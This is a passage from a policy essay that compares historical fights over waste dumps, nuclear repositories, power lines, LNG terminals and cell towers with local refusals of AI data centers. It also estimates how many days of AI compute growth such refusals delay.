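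Environmental groups raised concerns about toxicity, and the Bahamas plan collapsed. The ship spent two years looking for somewhere to unload. Its crew dumped more than 2,000 tons of ash in Haiti before the government ordered them to leave. The ship was empty when it reached Singapore under a new name in November 1988, and the captain later testified that the crew had dumped the rest in the Atlantic and Indian Oceans. In Haiti the ash lay uncovered on a beach where children played, according to The Seattle Times' *Garbage ash that nobody wanted* (2000). The ash came back to the United States, where regulators tested it and classed it as non-hazardous, and in 2002 it went into a Pennsylvania landfill.

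The Khian Sea was one of many such cases. CSIS's *The Basel Convention* explains that as disposal became more expensive in rich countries during the 1980s, traders shipped toxic waste to Africa and Eastern Europe. The outcry led governments to adopt the Basel Convention in 1989. The treaty bars exporters from shipping hazardous waste without the receiving government's written consent.

Many poorer countries wanted a ban on hazardous waste exports from richer countries, because a poor or corrupt government might consent to waste it could not handle. In 1994 the members of the Basel Convention decided to stop these exports from the richer countries of the OECD to the rest of the world. A binding amendment was adopted in 1995 but took effect only in December 2019, according to the Basel Convention's *Entry into force of amendment to UN treaty boosts efforts*. It binds only countries that accept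 it. Down To Earth's *Basel Ban Amendment becomes law* listed the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and India among those that had not accepted it. Australia still had not by April 2026, according to Basel Action Network's *Country Status*, and the United States has never ratified the convention itself.

In *Waste of Effort?*, Kellenberg and Levinson compared yearly waste shipments between pairs of countries before and after one of them joined the treaty. They found "almost no evidence" that the treaty had reduced the trade. Their study predates the ban, and trade records miss smuggled waste. The treaty may also have improved how countries handled waste without reducing the amount they shipped. Even so, the ban came three decades after the scandals that prompted it, and it does not bind the United States, where the Khian Sea took on its cargo.

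### Yucca Mountain

Local resistance to nuclear waste had different results for different kinds of waste.

| Kind of waste | What it is | Where it goes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spent fuel | Used fuel from power reactors, dangerous for many thousands of years | Pools and steel-and-concrete casks, mostly at the plants that used it |
| Transuranic waste | Tools, clothing and debris contaminated with plutonium, mostly from making weapons | A federal repository in New Mexico, open since 1999 |
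| Low-level waste | Less radioactive material from reactors, hospitals and laboratories | Commercial sites in South Carolina, Texas, Utah and Washington |

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the Department of Energy to compare several places and build a deep repository for spent fuel, with a second expected to follow in another part of the country. The host state could veto the choice, but both houses of Congress could vote to override the veto. Utilities would pay a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear power, and in return the department would start collecting their spent fuel by 31 January 1998.

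In May 1986 the department chose three western finalists: Yucca Mountain in Nevada, Deaf Smith County in Texas, and Hanford in Washington. With the midterm elections a few months away, it also suspended the search for a second site, which had caused protests across the East and Midwest. People in the West concluded that politics had replaced the scientific comparison Congress had promised.

In December 1987 Congress ended the comparison and told the department to study only Yucca Mountain. Supporters argued that studying three sites would waste billions of dollars. But the Speaker of the House came from Texas and the majority leader from Washington, while Nevada had only two representatives. Nevadans still call the law the "Screw Nevada" bill.

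Nevada refused permits, sued repeatedly, and in 1989 made it illegal to store high-level nuclear waste in the state. Its governor vetoed the Yucca Mountain repository in 2002, and Congress overrode the veto within three months. Nevada gained influence as the years passed, because Harry Reid, a Nevada senator since January 1987, became majority leader in 2007. In 2010 the Obama administration tried to withdraw the Energy Department's license application, and Congress stopped funding the project. By then the government had spent about $15 billion on it.

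The repository's safety never got a full hearing. In 2015 the NRC's staff finished a review that a court had ordered the agency to resume. The staff found that the design met most requirements but that the department lacked the necessary land and water rights.

More than 90,000 metric tons of spent fuel now sit at over 70 sites around the country. Utilities have sued the government for breaking its 1998 promise and won more than $10 billion in damages, but the money comes from a permanent federal fund for legal judgments, so Congress does not have to vote on the payments. Because casks can hold the fuel safely for decades, it is easier for members of Congress to leave the fuel where it is than to choose a place to bury it. The lack of a disposal site also keeps California's ban on new reactors in force.

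### How New Mexico came to accept a repository

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, or WIPP, stores transuranic waste in salt beds about 2,150 feet below the desert near Carlsbad, New Mexico. Local leaders invited the federal government to consider the area in the 1970s, when its potash mines were losing jobs. Many people elsewhere in the state opposed the plan.

New Mexico gained more control than Nevada ever did. In 1978 the state set up the Environmental Evaluation Group, a federally funded team of scientists who checked the Department of Energy's work and were independent of the department. The state sued in 1981 and won an agreement on further tests and consultation. After the group criticized the department's first design for the containers that would carry waste by road, the department replaced it.

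In 1992 Congress passed a law addressing several of New Mexico's concerns about the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP). It limited how much waste WIPP could hold, barred spent fuel and high-level waste, and required the EPA to certify the site and review it every five years. Much of the waste also contains toxic chemicals, so New Mexico regulates the site under the same hazardous waste law that Congress tightened in 1984. The first truckload of waste arrived in March 1999, about 20 years after Congress authorized the project.

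Oversight did not prevent accidents. In February 2014 a drum packed with the wrong absorbent burst and released radiation, and WIPP took no new waste for about three years. The Environmental Evaluation Group had already closed because its federal funding ended in 2004. But New Mexico still controlled the site's hazardous waste permit and used that authority to obtain a settlement worth about $74 million from the Department of Energy.

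WIPP is only one case, and other factors helped it open. Carlsbad wanted the jobs, the salt was suitable for burying waste, and the state received money for roads. Still, New Mexico had a say in the terms from early on, whereas Congress chose Nevada after abandoning a comparison of sites in which Nevada might have ranked first.

### The low-level waste compacts

By 1979 only three states, Nevada, South Carolina and Washington, were taking the country's low-level radioactive waste. That year their governors temporarily closed the sites or cut what they would accept. In 1980 Congress responded by making each state responsible for its own waste. States could form compacts to share a site, and a compact with a site could refuse waste from states outside it.

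No state had opened a new site by 1985, so Congress added deadlines and surcharges. As a last resort, a state that failed to arrange disposal would have to take ownership of the waste produced inside its borders or pay for any harm caused by its failure to do so. New York began looking for a site, and residents of Allegany County physically blocked the inspectors until Governor Mario Cuomo suspended the search in 1990.

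New York and two of its counties then challenged the law. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress could not force a state to take ownership of the waste or regulate it on federal instructions. The Court upheld the surcharges and the right of compacts to exclude outsiders, so Congress could still reward states that cooperated.

Only one new disposal site has opened under the compact system, in Andrews County, Texas, in 2012. The country managed without more sites partly because the volume of low-level waste fell by more than half during the 1980s. Disposal had become expensive, so companies compressed their waste and produced less of it, much as Szasz described for chemical waste.

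### Texas, New Mexico and spent fuel in 2025

Andrews County was willing to take low-level waste but not spent fuel. When a company proposed storing thousands of tons of spent fuel next to the existing site, county commissioners objected, and in September 2021 Texas banned such storage. Days later, the NRC licensed the project anyway.

Texas challenged the license, and a federal appeals court canceled it. In June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3 in *NRC v. Texas*. Texas had sent the NRC comments but had not become a party to the licensing case, so it had no right to challenge the result. The Court did not decide whether the NRC may license private storage away from reactors, and it left the state's ban in place.

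The ruling also helped Holtec, a company that held a license for a similar site in New Mexico. In October 2025 Holtec confirmed that it was abandoning the project, which New Mexico had passed a law to stop in 2023. In January 2026 the Department of Energy asked states whether they would volunteer to host nuclear campuses that could include waste disposal. The country still has no permanent repository for spent fuel.

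### Would refused data centers force a national decision?

Waste fights forced national decisions because the waste already existed and had to go somewhere, but that was not always enough. Spent nuclear fuel also has to go somewhere, and it has forced no decision since 2010. Congress faced much stronger pressure when voters found it unbearable to leave the waste where it was, as in the basements of Love Canal.

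Refusing a data center puts neither kind of pressure on Congress, because nothing dangerous stays behind and no other town has to accept the project. The company loses time and money, but it can apply in another county or build abroad. If it can't find a site anywhere, its customers may pay more or wait longer for AI services, which is a weaker reason for Congress to act than poisoned groundwater.

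Congress might still step in if local refusals became common enough to delay AI companies, whose chips lose value quickly, or to threaten federal officials' goal of keeping the United States ahead of China. But it would be deciding where data centers should go, and that decision could fall on a state with few votes, as the choice of Yucca Mountain did. Congress would not have to settle at the same time how developers test their models.

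Szasz's scissor effect also applies poorly to AI. A factory that produced less waste because disposal was expensive had reduced the hazard itself. If refusals to allow data centers make computing power expensive, a developer has a reason to train the same model with fewer chips, and that model would be no safer. Pause advocates could still see a gain if the expense led developers to train fewer or less capable models.

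The closest AI equivalent to leaking waste drums is a dangerous model that people have already downloaded and copied. Zoning boards cannot block copies that already exist, and the developer cannot recall them. If such a model caused serious harm, voters might demand national rules as urgently as they did after Love Canal, whether or not anyone had blocked a data center.

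## When does local refusal end in the loss of local power?

Congress overrode Nevada's veto of Yucca Mountain within three months, but it has had much less success overriding states on power lines. Since 2005 a federal agency has had limited authority to approve some lines that states hold up. The agency never used the original authority, and the process for using a 2021 revision was still unfinished in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

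In a Bloomberg Law article posted by the law firm Bracewell (2026), experts suggest that the federal government could try to preempt local data center bans, as it has tried to do in fights over gas pipelines and long-distance power lines. Of these two precedents, only pipelines are encouraging for the data center industry.

### Why one state can stop a power line

A company that wants to build a high-voltage line across several states needs approval from a utility commission or siting board in each one, which decides whether the line is needed and whether the route is acceptable. Approval usually comes with eminent domain, the power to take private land in return for compensation. Without that power, one landowner who won't sell can hold up the project. A line with a gap is useless, so one state's refusal ends the project unless the company can go around that state.

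The risk of rejection grows with each state a line crosses. If three states each have an independent 80% chance of approving it, the chance that all three approve is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

State regulators also have little reason to count benefits that go to other states. *FERC Takes Important Steps to Improve Siting of Transmission Lines*, by NRDC, an environmental group that wants more lines, notes that states lack the information and authority to consider the full benefits of a multistate line. In 2007 Arizona rejected a line that would have carried power from Arizona to Southern California, after California had approved its own portion. Arizona would have hosted the line while Californians received most of the benefit, so the refusal made sense for Arizona. Defenders of the current system say its purpose is to let each state protect its own residents.

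Congress long ago gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power sales, the authority to approve the routes of interstate gas pipelines. Congress has never given FERC the same authority over power lines.

### Twenty years of the federal backstop

In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and Congress became more willing to intervene. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 created backstop siting authority for transmission lines. The Department of Energy could designate "national interest" corridors where a shortage of lines was causing congestion. Inside a corridor, FERC could issue a permit that carried the power of eminent domain if a state had "withheld approval for more than one year."

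FERC read "withheld approval" to include cases where a state had rejected an application. In *Piedmont Environmental Council v. FERC* (2009), a federal appeals court disagreed, 2–1. The majority reasoned that withholding approval means failing to decide, so it does not cover a rejection. They added that Congress would have said so clearly if it had wanted to take away the states' power to refuse a line. The dissenting judge thought that denying approval was plainly withholding it.

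The ruling left the backstop with very little use, because it put only states that failed to decide on an application within a year at risk. A state that opposed a line could protect itself by rejecting the application before then.

Two years later, another appeals court canceled the only two corridors the department had designated. The court found that the department had not properly consulted the affected states (Congressional Research Service, *Electricity Transmission Permitting Reform*, 2025). No energy secretary designated another corridor in the years that followed.

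In 2021 Congress amended the law so that FERC may consider a transmission line that a state has denied, although FERC doesn't have to approve the line. In May 2024 FERC issued Order 1977, which set out how it would use the revised authority. Its earlier proposal, as described by the law firm Steptoe, aimed to speed up filing. The final order still made developers wait a year after applying to a state before starting the federal process, and it added protections for landowners.

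The new authority still depended on the department designating corridors. In 2024 it proposed ten, then narrowed the list to three. *DOE cancels 3 national transmission corridors, citing ‘Green New Scam’* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the department canceled those three as well in August 2026, under a different president. Congress had granted the authority, but its use also depended on officials' willingness.

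Congress made a third attempt with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which passed the Senate by 62 votes to 33 in November 2026 and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December, according to Heatmap's *The Big Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill Is Headed to Trump’s Desk* (2026). President Trump was widely expected to sign it that week. St. John (2026), in *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill*, says the bill makes the backstop workable by clarifying that developers can go to FERC after a year if states have neither approved nor denied a line.

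*BAAJA gives federal regulators ‘bigger hammer’ to break transmission blocks* (DiGangi, 2026) quotes Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat, who considers the bill's rules for sharing the cost of new lines its most important part. Harder reasonably hopes they will encourage states to cooperate, since a state that pays only for the benefits it receives has less reason to refuse.

### The Maine corridor

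Local opponents of a power line can win a vote and still fail to stop it, even if the federal government never intervenes. Massachusetts wanted hydroelectric power from Quebec and first chose a route through New Hampshire, whose siting committee unanimously rejected it in 2018. Massachusetts then turned to the New England Clean Energy Connect, a 145-mile line through Maine. Part of it required a new corridor through the forest near the Canadian border.

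Maine's regulators approved the line. Opponents tried to overturn the approval by referendum in 2020, but Maine's highest court kept the question off the ballot because it asked voters to decide a particular case rather than make a law. Construction began in January 2021. Opponents wrote a second question that would retroactively ban such lines from the region, and owners of competing power plants helped fund the campaign against the line. The question passed in November 2021 with 59% of the vote, and the company stopped work.

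In August 2022 the court ruled that the ban could not apply to this project if the company had already built a substantial part of it in good faith, because Maine's constitution would then give the company a vested right to finish. The company had spent about $450 million by the time of the vote. In April 2023 a jury unanimously found that it had built in good faith, and work resumed that August. The line began commercial operation in January 2026. It cost roughly $1.5 billion, up from an early estimate of about $950 million.

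Maine voters kept their power over future lines but lost it over the one they were voting on. Under the same principle, a data center developer that has permits and has spent heavily on construction can often continue under the old rules. Miklian notes that permits establish rights under the rules in force when officials issue them.

### How Congress took LNG terminals away from the states

Liquefied natural gas, or LNG, is natural gas cooled to about −162°C so that ships can carry it. In the early 2000s American gas prices rose, and companies proposed dozens of terminals to import LNG. Coastal residents worried about fires, explosions and attacks on tankers. In 2004 voters in Harpswell, Maine, rejected a proposed terminal, and a company abandoned plans for another in Eureka, California.

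California also claimed authority over an LNG terminal planned for the port of Long Beach. FERC claimed that authority for itself, and the dispute went to court. Congress settled it in the same 2005 act that created the weak backstop for power lines. The act gave FERC "exclusive authority" to approve or deny the siting, construction, expansion or operation of LNG terminals on land and in state waters.

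Under the act, coastal states kept their authority under federal laws on air, water and coastal zones. Baltimore County in Maryland changed its zoning to keep out a terminal at Sparrows Point, but a federal court struck down the ban in 2008. Maryland then refused the project a water quality certificate, and the same court upheld the refusal in 2009. New York used its coastal review to stop a floating terminal in Long Island Sound that FERC had approved. In Long Beach, the harbor commissioners were able to end the project there in 2007 because the port owned the land.

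The law did change which arguments could win. A town that thought a terminal was dangerous had to persuade FERC, but a state could still refuse a terminal because it would pollute the water. As with nuclear plants, this gave opponents a reason to describe a safety concern as another kind of objection.

Most of the remaining cases ended because shale drilling produced so much domestic gas that the country no longer needed most of the import terminals. Companies converted several of them to export gas, and since 2016 they have shipped it from the Gulf Coast under the same exclusive federal authority. Congress had overridden the states to solve a gas shortage, and the override remained in force after the shortage ended.

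### How often people fight energy projects

Long Beach and Harpswell are memorable because people fought there. To find out how often that happens, the sociologists Doug McAdam and Hilary Boudet studied 20 communities facing risky energy projects, including LNG terminals, in *Putting Social Movements in Their Place* (2012). They chose the communities without first checking whether anyone had protested, whereas most earlier research had started with a movement and worked backward.

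There was very little organized opposition in the study's twenty cases. Residents were less likely to mobilize in places that already had a similar industry or needed the jobs. Where people objected, they mostly wrote letters and spoke at hearings. Twenty cases are too few to give a reliable national rate, but the study helps correct the impression from famous siting conflicts that organized opposition is common.

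LNG was an exception because opposition to it spread. On the West Coast, opponents of one terminal passed contacts and arguments to opponents of the next, and an objection to a particular site became an objection to any terminal on the coast. On the Gulf Coast, where many people already worked in the gas industry, fishing and environmental groups focused their objections on a design that warmed the gas with huge quantities of seawater and killed fish eggs and larvae. Louisiana's governor vetoed an offshore terminal over that design in 2006, and the company won approval after switching to a system that didn't use seawater in this way. Governors could veto offshore terminals because a separate law for deepwater ports gave them that power, and the 2005 act had not changed it.

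The two campaigns therefore asked for different things, and the Gulf campaign got a technical change quickly because a company could meet its demand.

Data centers have provoked more resistance than the projects McAdam and Boudet studied. But most counties with a recorded project in Miklian's data had adopted no restriction, though some may have had protests that failed.

### Cell towers and the radio emissions rule

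In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress took away local governments' power to decide what level of radio wave exposure from mobile phone towers was safe, and settled the question nationally. Companies needed to build tens of thousands of towers, and some residents feared that the radio waves would make them sick. Without a national rule, thousands of zoning boards could each have reached a different view of what was safe.

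Section 704 of the act bars state and local governments from refusing a tower because of the environmental effects of its radio emissions, as long as the tower meets federal limits. The same section ordered the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telephones, to finish its pending rules on exposure within 180 days. The FCC adopted them in August 1996.

Towns kept their other zoning powers, so they can still refuse a tower because it is too tall or spoils a view. But they must give written reasons supported by substantial evidence, decide within a reasonable time, and avoid banning service altogether. The FCC later set deadlines for these decisions, and in 2013 the Supreme Court upheld its authority to do so.

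The FCC's 1996 limits on radiofrequency exposure are the clearest precedent for the hope that local resistance could produce a national safety standard. They are binding nationwide and have lasted through five presidents. But towns can't set stricter limits, and the FCC has had little pressure to revisit its own. In 2019 it decided to keep them, and in 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that it had not adequately explained why. The court did not find the limits unsafe, but for 25 years local governments had been unable to act on any new evidence.

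### State laws on who may refuse a data center

States can take back the zoning power they give to towns, and West Virginia has done so for data centers. A 2025 law prevents counties and municipalities from limiting the creation of data centers "in any way," according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. The state's legislators cited competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks. The law also exempts some data center information from public records requests and sends most of the tax revenue away from local governments, MultiState reports. Other states have shortened municipalities' deadlines for processing applications or narrowed the grounds for rejecting them.

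West Virginia acted before the 2026 wave of local restrictions, and other states would now find it harder to do the same. *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026), from the libertarian, pro-building magazine Reason, argues that states have overridden local limits on housing but are unlikely to do so for something as unpopular as data centers. Housing also benefits people who vote in the state, such as renters, while the people who benefit from a data center's computing power are spread around the world and mostly don't know which building serves them.

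Several states have moved the other way. In August 2026, Pennsylvania's governor signed an order requiring local approval before the state issues permits, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026). After vetoing Maine's moratorium, Governor Mills signed a law that bars data centers from some state business incentives. South Dakota requires large facilities to cover their own costs and lets local governments regulate or block them, according to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner.

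Local control can also favor data centers. In Utah, the Box Elder County commission unanimously advanced a 40,000-acre data center despite protests. In November 2026, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, asked Cochise County to postpone decisions on a proposed SpaceX data center. The county board replied that she had no legal basis for intervening in a local zoning decision, Heatmap reports. A statewide moratorium would override counties that want a data center as well as support those that don't.

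Hundreds of local decisions may be worse for the companies than one unfavorable state law. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that most states had at least one local moratorium by August. Each new set of rules adds time and expense, and hundreds of councils are harder to lobby than one legislature. Companies therefore have a reason to seek preemption even where they expect to win most local disputes.

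### What the federal government has overridden so far

President Trump's order of July 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, directs federal agencies to speed up environmental reviews and make federal land available. According to MultiState, it leaves state authority over land use, zoning and utilities in place. A president can change how federal agencies issue permits, but generally needs Congress to override a county's zoning. The legal publisher Mondaq (2026) reports that nobody had sued over the order by March 2026.

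Federal land offers a way around zoning. The Department of Energy has chosen four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for AI data centers. Local zoning does not ordinarily bind the federal government on its own land, and a private company leasing the land might escape it too. But the company would probably still have to follow state environmental rules. In 1987 the Supreme Court allowed California to require an environmental permit from a mining company working in a national forest, but assumed that the state could not dictate how the land was used. A data center on federal land also needs water and power lines that may cross land outside the site.

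In December 2025, Trump signed an order calling for a federal law to preempt state AI laws. The administration said it would leave state data center laws alone but made an exception for "generally applicable permitting reforms," according to AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation*. The institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, expects the exception to reach data center permits. An earlier House bill might have gone further. Its 2025 moratorium on state and local AI rules would have stopped local governments from restricting data centers, according to *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability* from Center for American Progress Action, a Democratic-leaning advocacy group. The Senate removed the moratorium before the bill became law.

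Federal officials have been more willing to intervene in electricity. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked FERC to regulate how customers drawing more than 20 megawatts connect to the interstate grid, a matter states had mostly handled. Federal control over these connections could stop a state from using them as an informal veto, but it would not let a developer build where a county forbids it.

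BAAJA requires federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their own electricity and the grid upgrades they need, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). Senator Martin Heinrich, a sponsor, estimates that data centers could contribute about $55 billion to transmission over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under current policy. The bill also limits lawsuits under federal environmental law, including the statute that opponents used at Calvert Cliffs.

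*How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports faster construction, divides the bill into 12 topics, including transmission, environmental review and protection for electricity customers. None is a federal override of local data center zoning, and none concerns the safety of AI models.

### Developers in court

Companies can challenge a refusal under existing law. In Michigan, a zoning ordinance generally can't completely exclude a lawful land use for which there is a demonstrated need, and the developer in Saline Township relied on that rule before the township settled. Pennsylvania courts require each municipality to allow every lawful kind of business somewhere, so even under the state's new order, a township that bans data centers outright risks losing control over where one goes.

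Under these rules, a town that permits data centers in one industrial zone, with strict limits on noise and water, is in a stronger legal position than a town that bans them everywhere. State laws can also be challenged. Mondaq lists possible claims under the Telecommunications Act, the Constitution's protection of contracts, and its ban on taking property without compensation. Some of those claims are speculative, and courts have had little time to test them in data center cases.

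### When safety rules came with the override

The earlier overrides differ in what communities received when they lost the power to refuse.

| Law | Decision that moved upward | Safety rule that came with it | What states or towns kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications Act, 1996 | Whether a tower's radio emissions are acceptable | National exposure limits, completed that year | Zoning on other grounds, with conditions |
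| Energy Policy Act, 2005 (LNG) | Siting and operation of terminals | Emergency plans, with developers sharing state and local costs | State reviews under federal air, water and coastal laws |
| Energy Policy Act, 2005, amended 2021 (power lines) | Some lines in national corridors | None | The final decision in practice |
| West Virginia data center law, 2025 | Whether a town may limit data centers | None for AI models | Almost nothing on data centers |

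In the two cases with safety rules, the danger people feared came from the facility itself. To credibly override towns that feared radio waves from cell towers, Congress needed a federal agency to decide how much exposure was safe, so it adopted a safety standard. For LNG, federal safety rules already existed, and Congress added emergency planning that coastal governments had wanted.

How much local power survived depended more on who else needed the project. A refusal at one point on a power line harms customers in other states, which is a strong argument for an override, but senators from all 50 states have a reason to defend their own state's veto. LNG terminals affected a few coastal states, and FERC already controlled interstate gas pipelines, so extending its authority to the terminals was a smaller step.

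Data centers fall somewhere between the two. Many states now have local restrictions to defend, as they did with power lines. But a county that refuses a data center doesn't leave a gap in a network, so Congress has less reason to intervene.

If Congress does override local refusals, its concessions will probably address the complaints behind them. Cell towers, for example, got a radiation standard because people had refused them over radiation. BAAJA already addresses energy bills, and MultiState found 27 states advancing laws in 2026 that would make developers pay their energy costs. Congress could also attach rules on frontier models to an override, but it would need a reason other than the objections towns have raised.

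## Does blocking a site reduce compute, or move it to places with weaker rules?

A developer blocked in one county can apply in the next without any help from Congress. Schrager, in *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums*, calls state control over AI infrastructure largely an illusion, because "if one state doesn't build data centers, another will." Depp (2026), in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, argues that demand for computing will outlast any ban, so construction moves elsewhere, along with the investment and tax revenue. Both are free-market critics of moratoria. If they are right, local resistance moves compute but barely reduces the total, and its effect on safety depends on the rules in the new location.

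### How many days a refusal buys

Suppose opponents block a share s of the compute that would otherwise exist at some date, and companies rebuild a fraction r of the blocked compute elsewhere in time. The shortfall is then s(1 − r). If compute grows by a factor g each year, the delay in years is:

ln(1 / (1 − s(1 − r))) / ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula gives the time ordinary growth takes to make up the shortfall. Compute multiplies by g^d in d years, so the delay is the value of d at which g^d times the reduced stock equals the planned stock.

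The research institute Epoch AI found that the world's AI compute had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but a November 2026 entry in its *Our latest work* puts the past year's increase at 2.6-fold. At that rate, if opponents block 10% of compute and companies rebuild 70% of the blocked compute elsewhere, total compute is 3% lower than it would have been, a delay of about 12 days. If companies rebuild none of it, the delay is about 40 days.

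The result depends on the growth rate, as these delays for a 10% block show.

| Yearly growth | What it describes | 70% rebuilt elsewhere | None rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6× | Capacity to run AI agents, past year | 7 days | 25 days |
| 3.3× | All AI compute, average since 2022 | 9 days | 32 days |
| 2.6× | All AI compute, past year | 12 days | 40 days |
| 1.5× | A hypothetical slump | 27 days | 95 days |

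A slump is possible for reasons unrelated to siting. In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) attribute a November market crash that erased some $3 trillion to doubts about whether AI revenue can repay the investment. They cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner of $7 trillion in spending through 2030 against $3.6 trillion in related revenue. In a slump, each refusal would cause more days of delay on paper, but companies would also have spare sites and might have dropped many of the refused projects anyway.

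A 10% block is a generous assumption about what opponents have achieved so far. Developers had cancelled 10.6% of the 898 American projects that Miklian could date, for any reason. That figure counts projects, not compute, and covers only the United States. More of the projects still in planning may fail, though.

If opponents block 10% of the compute that companies add in one year, rather than 10% of the total, the total falls by only about 6% because the older chips keep running. The delay is then 24 days if companies rebuild none of the blocked compute.

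Repeating the block every year may add little to the delay. If companies' later plans stay the same, the shortfall approaches 10% of all compute and the delay levels off at 40 days. If companies instead pay for each year's building out of revenue from the compute they already have, the losses compound, and the delay is about 73 days after three years.

These delays are in compute, but AI also improves because researchers find better methods. If better methods tripled what a given amount of compute could do each year, the 40-day delay would shrink to about 19 days. The true delay would probably be between 19 and 40 days, since researchers need compute to test new methods.

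### Narayanan's estimate of 5 to 10 hours

Masley reports a far smaller estimate from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, that a one-year ban in a single state would set AI back by roughly 5 to 10 hours. The estimate assumes that companies build none of the blocked data centers elsewhere. Masley considers that unrealistic, so the real delay would be even shorter.

Masley doesn't give the share of compute that Narayanan assigned to the state, but the formula gives a rough estimate. At current growth, a delay of 5 to 10 hours corresponds to losing 0.05% to 0.1% of compute. If a state lost 2% of the world's compute and none of it was rebuilt, the delay would be about eight days. So Narayanan must be assuming that a one-year ban affects very little compute, that progress depends heavily on things other than compute, or both.

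The first assumption is reasonable for a state like New York. Its pause covers permits for new projects and runs until July 2027, according to *'New York will lead the way'* (Sataua, 2026). According to Brookings, moratoria do not slow projects already under way. A pause also delays buildings that a permanent ban would prevent, so much of the shortfall disappears once they open.

The estimate would not hold if many states acted together. Goldman Sachs estimated that the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned American capacity. If those states blocked all of it permanently and companies rebuilt none of it elsewhere, the formula gives a delay of about seven and a half months. If companies rebuilt 70%, the delay would be about 55 days. Both figures overstate the global delay, because the 45% covers only American plans. But the rebuilt share would probably fall, since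 each state that restricts data centers leaves companies fewer places to build.

### Are sites scarce, or chips?

How much of a blocked data center's compute gets rebuilt elsewhere depends largely on what limits the industry at the time. If chips are scarce, the chips meant for a blocked site go to another one, and total compute hardly changes. If sites with power are scarce, the chips sit in storage until someone finds room for them, so blocking a site reduces compute.

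The main limit on compute has shifted between electricity and chips. Fortune (2025) reported that data centers in Santa Clara, California, stood empty for lack of grid power, and quoted a real estate executive who called the industry's difficulty "really a power-supply problem." In 2026 the rating agency Moody's considered the shortage of memory and other chips more pressing than local opposition. If that is still true, this year's refusals to allow data centers have reduced AI companies' compute only slightly. Refusals would reduce it more if chip production caught up, especially in places with spare electricity.

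Many proposed data centers will also probably never be built anywhere. Depp reports that companies had asked to connect about 1,800 projects to the Texas grid, totaling 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand. Data centers made up about 90% of that. When the state asked 377 companies for details of their plans, 28 replied. A developer that needs one building may apply in several places, so a county that rejects a duplicate application neither reduces compute nor moves it.

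### Has anyone stopped a training campus?

Blocking sites has apparently neither reduced frontier training compute nor moved it. Masley estimates that frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses and knows of no local refusal that has affected one. The locations of data centers make this plausible. Fortune found that the relatively small sites in Santa Clara serve nearby cloud customers, who pay more for the location. AI developers were putting their giant complexes in Texas, Pennsylvania, Louisiana and New Mexico, where electricity is cheaper. Opponents may have come closest to blocking a frontier campus in Saline Township, where the developer sued and went on to build.

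Stopping one of these campuses would still delay growth in the world's AI compute only slightly. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data center around the start of 2026 was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with computing power equal to about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The world's total was then more than 15 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Losing the campus's share, a little under 5%, with no replacement would set back the growth in compute by about 18 days.

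The developer that lost the site would suffer much more. If its compute grows fourfold a year, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's spending on compute is rising, and a refusal leaves it with a third less compute than it planned, it would be delayed by about 107 days.

But a company in that position can rent compute. Epoch AI finds that the top developers do not use most of the world's AI compute, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have been taking a larger share of it. A developer with enough money could outbid other users, who would then face the shortage. Epoch AI expects the top developers to hold a much larger share within a few years. A lost campus would then be harder to replace, so local resistance could matter more to frontier training in 2029 than it does now.

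Masley thinks restrictions mostly make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users while the dangerous training runs continue, so the public understands less and less of what the models can do. This is plausible for small urban sites but less certain for large ones, because the same building can train models and serve them. A company short of chips has to divide them between customers and research, so blocking a site meant for serving users could slow both.

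### Where refused American projects go

Nobody has systematically tracked where refused projects go next. Miklian's data include cancellations but not later applications, and he writes that following a firm's later proposals would show who faces the next development.

Most of the known moves are short. Three months after Tract withdrew its proposal west of Phoenix, it announced a similar one in the same area. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* reports that a project that met resistance in Memphis moved across the state line, and that some developers respond to local halts by targeting adjacent districts with weaker protections. Depp and the institute agree about this displacement, but Depp concludes that local bans are pointless, while the institute concludes that a national ban is necessary.

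When New York announced its pause in July 2026, trade groups warned that investment would go to Virginia, Texas and Georgia, the news site Forkast reported. But on 3 August, Texas Governor Abbott halted approvals for data centers seeking a grid connection until the state had audited them (Cobler (2026), *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The audit covers up to 300 projects (Cobler (2026), *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*). Officials said the pause could change the grid operator's long-term forecast of electricity demand (Walton (2026), *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

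In September, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, voted to pause new applications. Data Center Dynamics, which published *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*, also reported that vote. Georgia's incoming governor wants a pause as well.

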